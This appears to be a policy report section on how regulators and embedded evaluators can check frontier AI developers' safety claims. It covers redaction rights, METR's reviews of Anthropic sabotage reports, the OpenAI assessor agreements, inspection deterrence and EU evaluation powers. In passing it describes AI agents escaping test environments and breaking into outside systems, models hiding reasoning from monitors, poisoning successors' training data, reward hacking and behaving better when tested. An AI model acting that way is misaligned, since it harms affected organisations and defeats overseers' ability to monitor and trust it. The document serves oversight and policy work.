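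Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model is not enough, for three reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the AI company long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. And models may notice that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo points out that the problem arose during development, long before a pre-release test would have taken place.

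The investigation of that attack showed that access to records is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to read them. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

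### Why it matters who picks the evidence

Suppose a developer has logs from 50 tests of a safeguard and a reviewer has time to read ten. If the safeguard is sound, all 50 logs are clean. If it is unsound, ten of the 50 show a failure. The regulator starts 80% confident that the safeguard is sound, and the reviewer reports ten clean logs.

If the reviewer picked the ten logs at random, finding them all clean is strong evidence that the safeguard is sound. If the safeguard were unsound, ten random logs would all be clean only about 8% of the time, so the regulator's confidence rises to about 98%. If the developer picked the logs, it could have found ten clean ones whether or not the safeguard was sound. A developer determined to look good would always pick clean logs, so confidence should then stay at 80%, however carefully the reviewer read them.

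A regulator usually won't know how the developer chose which logs to hand over. Suppose that half of the developers with an unsound safeguard would leave out the failures, and the other half would choose logs without regard to the results. Ten clean logs would then raise confidence that the safeguard is sound to about 88%. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than the same report on logs that the reviewer picked.

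A reviewer's criticism remains credible even when the developer chose which logs to share. The developer had an incentive to leave out failures, so if the reviewer still finds one, the other 40 logs are unlikely to look better. A regulator can therefore give more weight to a reviewer's objections than to its approval when both are based on logs the developer selected.

Letting the reviewer choose what to see only partly solves the problem, because the reviewer can't ask for something without knowing it exists. An index of every test the developer ran would help, but the developer writes it and might omit a forgotten or abandoned test without meaning to hide anything.

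### What disclosure consists of

A contract also has to settle several separate publication rights: who controls the conclusions, who may redact the evidence and on what grounds, and whether the reviewer may tell readers that something is missing. Developers tend to be most willing to give reviewers control of the conclusions, since these rarely reveal trade secrets.

The right to describe what is missing can be important. Suppose a reviewer concludes that a risk is low and the developer removes a page of evidence. Unless the reviewer may write "our conclusion depends heavily on the missing page", readers will think they have seen the whole case and won't know that they are taking the conclusion on trust.

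Reviewers lacked this right in a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to assess how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary, to let OpenAI redact it, and not to disclose the redactions independently. They said they had found several vulnerabilities and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. A regulator reading the summary would know that problems had existed but could not tell how much OpenAI had cut.

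### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and it has described the first review in unusual detail. In the report under review, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

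According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team began work on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave the team the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic already had all of this material and had decided to share it.

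METR then asked for evidence of its own choosing. It wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to say whether each was true and explain why. Two of the assumptions were that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant capability, and that there was no known reason for the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look misleadingly innocent. METR followed up on five matters, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

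METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still have them, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR followed up by asking for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

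Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone. The company seems to have answered before it had looked hard enough, which could happen at any large organisation. A reviewer who relied on the first answer would have unknowingly repeated the mistake.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three general claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could do a significant amount of harmful reasoning without writing any of it down. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. That argument was sensible in 2025, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable, so a regulator should not apply METR's conclusion to later models.

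An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, compared with nine and three in the final version. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference is not an exact count of fixes. But a regulator can see from it that Anthropic changed its report in response to criticism, which a final statement of agreement alone would not have shown.

METR also disclosed the limits of its review. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. It was able to interview only one employee to check the checklist answers, and it could not publish those answers. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

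Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons applied, whether the company had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. It found the redactions small and justified on balance. For the redactions that mattered most to its assessment, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing text, and Anthropic added some information. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication but made no changes.

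### Criticising an argument and building one

In this first review, METR mostly examined an argument that Anthropic had written. It gave each claim separate ratings for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information, and METR's own agreement with the claim. The separate ratings are useful because a true conclusion can rest on a poor argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, for example, but found significant problems in the reasoning for it.

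METR (2026) followed a similar procedure in March 2026 for a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text and the same four questions about redactions. It was harsher about the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's own research had found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

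A verdict of "inadequately supported" means that the developer's argument doesn't support its conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but a regulator should take the finding seriously. If the developer has to show that its safety work is adequate, it hasn't yet done so, and the regulator can send it back for better evidence.

A reviewer may need to gather evidence independently of the developer's argument to find out whether a conclusion is true. METR has moved toward this. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. In its October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR went further and reached its own conclusions about a question on which Anthropic holds most of the evidence.

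An independent reviewer who asks better questions is likely to collect more confidential information, so the report may become more reliable but harder for outsiders to check. In 2025, Anthropic removed only small parts of its own report, and the public could follow most of the argument that METR criticised. In October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

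### A report on several companies at once

METR also assessed several developers together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

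METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The assessment covered whole companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of product releases. It can therefore cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

The approval step makes the public report a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose two developers fail to monitor some of their agents, and only one lets METR publish that fact. Readers will think worse of the more candid company. A regulator that received all the private reports could see that both companies had the same problem, and could compare what each wanted to keep out of the public report.

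### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Reuters reported that evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and only METR has reached it.

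METR's six embedded staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact information in categories that it describes as narrow and defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

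These are the strongest publication rights that either company has announced for an embedded evaluator. Yet a narrow category of information can still cover most of what matters to a particular question. Information about training methods, for example, is a small part of what a company knows but a large part of the evidence on how fast AI is improving AI.

The rule on architecture could also matter. METR's 2025 checklist included the assumption that the model did not perform especially large amounts of computation between the words it wrote, where it might reason without leaving a trace. A reviewer who cannot see the architecture would find this hard to confirm and might have to take the company's word. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

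### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". The list covers almost every kind of access, but the condition means an assessor may not get all of it.

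Apollo Research largely chose the four claims about subversion that its team will assess, which is a real strength of the review. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out nearly the same claims on 1 October, six weeks before the agreement. OpenAI kept more control over the evidence than over the claims. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

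Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement.

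*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, selected internal tests, many past transcripts and documents about OpenAI's safety arguments. They can also use some of Transluce's own tests. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

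At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If a released model behaves well but an internal one deceives its users, the public report will include only the first result. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redaction to that committee.

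METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

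Goodfire's engagement with OpenAI is hard to count as a review. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. In thezvi's view, this looks much like contract work. A regulator should probably treat it as part of the safety work, which someone else would have to review.

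The table sets the terms of Anthropic's tiers beside the two most detailed OpenAI agreements.

| Arrangement | What the reviewers examine | Staff and time | What the company can remove | What the reviewers can say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow topics, such as one chapter of a risk report | Depends on the job | Anything, because it must approve publication | What Anthropic approves |
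| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Depends on the job | Information it requires them to redact | Whether they object to the redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; access had begun by 15 October 2026 | Information in predefined categories | Whether the redactions were justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Six staff for four months | Confidential information, including evidence | How redactions affect the conclusions; which questions they could not assess |
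| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused; how limits affected the conclusions |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest of these. Six people with an employee's access still have to choose what to read, though, so the broader review won't necessarily produce a more useful report. Apollo may answer its four questions more firmly under its narrower agreement. A regulator would benefit from both kinds of review, because the broad one might uncover a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

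### Why developers restrict reviewers, and what critics reply

Developers worry most about losing secrets to competitors. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that embedded staff could take proprietary information to a rival. The same few organisations also work for several developers. The companies therefore discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

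The fear of leaks is reasonable, and it supports redacting a training method from a public report. It gives much less support to letting developers control experts' conclusions, and almost none to banning experts from saying that something was redacted. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have partly accepted this. Reuters reported that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, and that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

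Anthropic gives a different reason for requiring newcomers to get its approval before they publish. It says they need time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship. A developer can often correct new reviewers' mistakes, but it could correct factual errors by commenting on a draft, without the power to stop publication. Requiring approval also gives newcomers a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic decides who moves up to the next tier.

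OpenAI's critics mainly object that it promised more access than it has given. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce has said that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also criticised the rules on which employees they may talk to.

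Reviewers who cannot see internal messages could miss important evidence. Formal documents record what a team decided to write down, often after the argument was over, whereas messages can show who objected and when. Companies have some reason to limit searches, because messages also contain private matters and secrets unrelated to safety, but a reviewer could search by topic or date under supervision.

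OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. OpenAI is right about the standards, and a pilot is a reasonable way to learn. But without common standards, each developer can set its own, and Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI has given its assessors very different amounts of time and access.

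thezvi takes a middle position that seems about right. He welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them and the partners are credible, but he thinks they fall short of Altman's commitment. The evaluators themselves have been careful not to oversell the work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

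### What a regulator would need to receive

These reviewers answer to the developer that gives them access and to the public that reads their redacted findings, but none of them reports to a regulator. Officials can read the public version, but they would learn considerably more from three additions.

The most obvious document for a regulator to request is an unredacted copy of the reviewers' report. Transluce is already preparing one for OpenAI's board committee, so sending it to a regulator would take almost no extra work. That copy would include the results on internal-only models, which the public will not see. The regulator might also need the reviewers' working papers, because even an unredacted report contains only what the reviewers chose to write. For example, METR's published 2025 checklist lists the questions without Anthropic's answers.

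Reviewers may not be free to hand over such a copy. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A regulator would want a confidentiality waiver like those in British skilled-person contracts or, better, a legal provision.

A list of refused requests would help the regulator interpret a favourable report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer refuses 10% of requests when its safety work is sound, because those requests touch on real secrets, and 40% when the work is unsound. A regulator that was 80% confident in the work should be only 50% confident after learning of one refusal. If the reviewer doesn't report the refusal, the regulator will remain 80% confident.

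The list should include the developer's reasons and the date of each request and answer. The dates matter because a document that arrives in the last week of a six-week engagement is nearly useless. Reviewers should also note what they wanted but did not request because they expected a refusal, since people stop making requests that a company always turns down.

The third addition is a duty to state which questions the review left unanswered. Apollo has said that it will list those it could not assess, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to play them down or omit them, and a duty would remove that choice. In the GPT-5.5 case, the open question was whether the final safeguards worked. A regulator with power over releases could have told OpenAI to let the institute finish its tests before the release, whereas a reader of the published findings could only note that the question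 was still open.

These additions could also backfire while reviews remain voluntary. A developer that expects every finding to reach a regulator may invite fewer reviewers, define their questions more narrowly or keep the riskiest models out of scope, which would make the reports less informative. The right to a copy would be safer if the regulator could also require a review and set its scope, because a developer could not then avoid scrutiny by declining to invite reviewers.

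## What direct inspection adds

Direct inspection lets the regulator's own staff see the safety work, while the reviewers' reports, even unredacted, only describe it. Inspectors with time for only 20 of the 200 claims cannot replace the reviewers, but they can find faults in the developer's work, such as a safeguard that someone switched off for a test and never switched back on. They can also check the reviewers' work, because a fault in a claim that a reviewer accepted means the reviewer missed something. And the prospect of an inspection can make people more careful, even if no inspector comes.

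Each of these purposes requires a different kind of visit. To find faults, officials should go where they suspect trouble, which will often be somewhere the reviewer did not look. To test the reviewer, they must re-examine something the reviewer checked, using the same version of the model and the same records, because otherwise a different result might only mean that something has changed since the review. To change the developer's behaviour, they must keep it from predicting what they will examine. The regulator must therefore decide how many of its 20 checks to devote to each purpose.

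### When the threat of inspection is enough

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning about deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to inspections, it implies that a developer that cares only about money will do its safety work properly if

chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > gain from cutting corners

The chance of detection is the chance that an inspection, if it happens, will find the problem. Suppose a developer could save $2 million by skipping some security tests, the penalty is $10 million, and inspectors would notice half the time. Each inspection then costs a cheating developer $5 million on average, so the regulator has to inspect at least 40% of cases to remove the profit from skipping the tests.

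A regulator that picks 20 of 200 claims at random inspects 10% of them, which makes the expected penalty $500,000. It could raise the penalty to $40 million, or it could draw its 20 checks from the 50 most important claims, which would give each of those a 40% chance of inspection. But a developer that knew which 50 they were could do careless work on the other 150 without risking inspection, so the regulator would have to keep the list secret.

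More visits cannot make up for inspectors who notice very little. If inspectors would catch only 15% of such problems, an inspection would cost the developer just $1.5 million on average even if it were certain to happen, and skipping the tests would still be profitable.

The sums are much larger for frontier AI. Fines for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. If a shortcut let that company release a model a month early, the early release were worth €300 million, and inspectors would notice the shortcut half the time, the required inspection rate would again be 40%. But if the company expected a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, no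 inspection rate would be high enough to deter the shortcut.

Real developers don't care only about money, and many faults come from carelessness rather than calculation. Anthropic seems to have believed its first, mistaken answer to METR about the pressure that training had put on its model's reasoning. The threat of a fine could have prevented that mistake only by making the company check more carefully before answering. The condition also applies to reviewers, with back-checks like those in Gujarat in place of inspections.

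### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injury rates at these workplaces are high, and they usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which avoids this problem.

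*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible for a random inspection but didn't get one, matching each pair by industry and region. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no detectable harm to jobs, wages or sales, and 4.4% of the inspected firms closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

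The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because they did not trust the firms' logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries that the firm would not have recorded before. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

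An AI regulator could easily misread a similar rise in reported incidents, because a developer that starts searching its logs properly after an inspection will report more of them even if its models behave no worse. The regulator would need a measure that doesn't depend on how hard the developer looks, such as reports from companies whose systems the developer's agents broke into.

The California result probably understates the value of having inspectors. Firms in both groups knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison shows only what an actual visit added. Levine acknowledged that the method does not measure how the threat of a visit affects other workplaces.

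### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who ran the Gujarat audit experiment, also tested the state's own inspections, with less encouraging results. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment that doubled the inspection rate at one group of factories, with the regulator assigning the extra visits at random. These factories became only slightly more compliant.

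The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, which were heavily concentrated on factories it suspected. Half of all factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. That estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits did little.

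The deterrence condition suggests one reason for the weak effect. The regulator was most likely to punish the worst polluters, so a factory slightly over the limit could expect almost no penalty even if inspected, and doubling its chance of inspection would do little to deter it.

Two differences help reconcile the studies. California's regulator chose at random only within dangerous industries, so its random visits were already partly targeted. The California study also compared a random visit with no visit, whereas in Gujarat the worst factories were already getting frequent visits, so the extra random ones mostly reached factories with less to fix. Random visits seem to be very useful where inspectors would otherwise rarely go, but a regulator that has some idea where the worst faults are will usually gain more by inspecting those places.

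A regulator can also combine the methods by choosing at random from a list of high-risk workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial of a federal programme aimed at American workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) that each of these inspections prevented about 9% of serious injuries over five years, and that better targeting could have prevented roughly twice as many.

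Frontier developers are few enough that an AI regulator could visit all of them. It would mainly have to choose which models, claims and records to inspect. It could target claims that a reviewer doubted, or that rest on evidence the developer refused to show. However, Duflo and colleagues found that even a regulator with years of experience had poor information about which factories polluted, and an AI regulator will probably know less. It might therefore choose 15 of its 20 checks based on suspicion and five at random. The random checks give the developer a reason to take care everywhere and might reveal a kind of fault that nobody suspected.

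### Announced visits and preparation

Advance notice of an inspection gives a developer time to prepare, so the inspector may see the safety work at its best. Volkswagen went further, selling diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed a discrepancy with the test results when they measured emissions while driving. AI models that recognise a test and behave better during it create the same problem, even if nobody programmed them to do so.

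Unannounced inspections help, but people still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during unannounced inspections with those admitted in the weeks before and after. About 7.0% of patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that even unannounced inspectors see slightly better care than patients normally get.

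Some inspections require advance notice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack on each nuclear plant at least once every three years. It warns the plant beforehand, partly so that a second team of guards can protect the site during the exercise. If the guards lose despite the warning, the plant clearly has a problem, but a win is weaker evidence that they could stop a surprise attack. A regulator should interpret the result of an announced attempt to steal a model's weights the same way.

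An AI inspector has an advantage over a hospital inspector, because computers automatically keep records of past work. Staff can be on their best behaviour once they know an inspection is coming, so the regulator should ask mainly for records from before the developer knew of the visit, and order it not to delete anything in the meantime.

### Inspectors who lack expertise

A poor inspection can do more harm than no inspection if other people rely on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carried out three examinations and two investigations of Bernard Madoff's firm without discovering his enormous fraud, in which he reported trades that never happened for years. The SEC's inspector general concluded in 2009 that many of the staff involved were inexperienced, and that a simple inquiry to an outside party would have revealed that Madoff was not trading in the volumes he claimed.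 The SEC's visits also made the firm more credible to investors who knew of them.

Comparing Madoff's documents with records he did not control would have caught him, and it required little knowledge of finance. An AI inspector could do something similar where a developer rents its computers, by comparing the developer's list of test runs with the usage records of the company that owns the machines. If the developer lists 50 runs and the records suggest 80, the inspector should ask about the other 30. The inspector can notice this gap without being an expert, though an expert may be needed to judge whether the developer's explanation makes sense.

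### Reading a procedure and watching it run

A regulator that only reads a written procedure will miss any difference between the procedure and what staff do. For this reason, American aviation rules call for a demonstration that a full aircraft can be evacuated in 90 seconds with half its exits blocked, although manufacturers can sometimes replace part of the demonstration with analysis. Someone inspecting an AI developer could similarly ask staff to shut down a running agent and time how long they take.

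The incidents of July 2026 show how much an inspector can learn from direct inspection. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in software that stores copies of downloaded packages. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left the test environment connected to the internet.

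An inspector who read the procedures would have read that both companies ran these tests in isolated environments. If she had tried to open a web page from one of Anthropic's misconfigured environments, she could have found the mistake in a minute without knowing much about AI. At OpenAI, the page would probably have failed to load, and she would have wrongly concluded that the environment was isolated. It would have taken a skilled attacker to find the flaw that OpenAI's agents found in the storage software.

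### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers to inspect frontier AI models, and it started using them within weeks of their taking effect. In the last week of August 2026, its AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Many of the requests concerned copyright, but the leading developers also had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release.

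A request for information is the weakest form of direct inspection because the developer writes the answer. The threat of a fine makes lying risky, but a company can't report what it doesn't know. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the digital affairs commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. Companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and the Commission learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe.

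If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it can demand for this:

- the model's weights and source code;
- access to the computers that run the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it;
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

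The developer must meet the Commission's deadline and may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a developer could not meet its obligations with a connection too slow for large tests. These rules would remove the usage cap that many outside evaluators now complain about.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. Otherwise the developer could see which dangers they were testing for and fix only those, or prepare better answers before the next round. Without the logs, a remote test has some of the advantages of an unannounced visit, even though the developer knows it is under way.

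These powers have gaps. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's power to enter premises and interview people applies to certain AI systems, meaning products built on models, and not to the models themselves. The act's coverage before release is also unclear. Hardwareluxx reports that the act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that experts therefore doubt it applies to the July break-ins, which happened in that period. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market.

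The Commission also needs the practical means to use its legal access. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions a new lead scientific adviser who will support its testing. Security will be difficult because a copy of a model's weights on a government computer gives thieves a second place to steal them from. The Commission could reduce this risk by testing on the developer's own machines, but it would then depend on the developer to set them up honestly.

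The AI Office expects others to do some of the work. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation. Its questions include what access embedded evaluators need, when a developer may redact their findings, and whether a regulator should grade them. The Commission would be better placed than most to rely on such evaluators, because it could demand access to the same model and repeat part of their work.

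### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The British AI Security Institute cannot legally compel a developer to hand over a model, but it has more practice testing models than the European Commission. By May 2026, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model without getting access. The institute had already tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to another model. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so it, like the institute, could test only the models that developers chose to share.

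Testing in the United States also depends on developers' goodwill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, mostly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that these tests may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry. She points out that the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The White House was then considering a review of new models before release, but a bad result would not necessarily have stopped the release.

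Voluntary testing can still find faults, as it did when the British institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. But it is a poor deterrent, because the developer can refuse an inspection and faces no fine if the testers find a fault. The developer risks little beyond some damage to its reputation, and perhaps avoids even that if the findings stay private.

Government testers without legal powers have some of the same incentives as external experts, because they need the developer's goodwill to test its next model. It helps that their salaries don't depend on the developer, but their usefulness to their own government still does. Their reports should therefore also list any requests that the developer refused.

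Legal powers would not necessarily improve the British institute's tests, because developers that now share information freely might start sending lawyers to every meeting and giving the narrowest answers the law allows. The powers would probably be most useful if held in reserve for when a developer refuses access or wants to cut a test short.

### What an official can check without an expert

A regulator can save its scarce experts for difficult questions if ordinary officials do the checks that mainly require persistence. Officials can verify part of most claims directly, but the rest still requires expert judgement.

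| Claim | What an official can check | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The developer kept logs of a safety test | Open the logs, read the dates and compare the number of runs with computing records | Whether the model deceived its testers in any of the runs |
| The model scored 31% on a virology test | Watch staff rerun the test on the version that the official names | Whether the test measures the danger, and whether the model held back |
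| A safeguard is switched on | Send some forbidden requests from an ordinary customer account | Whether a determined attacker could get around it |
| Only 40 employees can copy the weights | Have someone who is not on the list try to do it | Whether an administrator or intruder has another route |
| An executive read the results before approving the release | Compare the dates and ask her what the results showed | Whether approval was reasonable given those results |

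Even the simple checks can mislead an official who works alone. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so a rerun that scores 28% instead of 31% may not mean that anyone misreported the first score. Developers may also give a convincing explanation for a gap in a log, whether or not it is a good one. The official could bring an expert from outside the original review team to interpret the findings, but should still personally decide which test to rerun and which account to use, so that the developer and the reviewer have no say in what the regulator looks at.

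## What informal checks add

Even when an official chooses which test to rerun herself, nearly everything she has read about the tests came from the developer or the reviewer. Informal checks draw on other sources, such as an engineer's remark over lunch, an anonymous email, or a glance into a half-empty office that should hold the team of 12 described in the developer's report. Such information is easy to gather and may be wrong, but it can help her find a faulty claim that she had no other reason to doubt.

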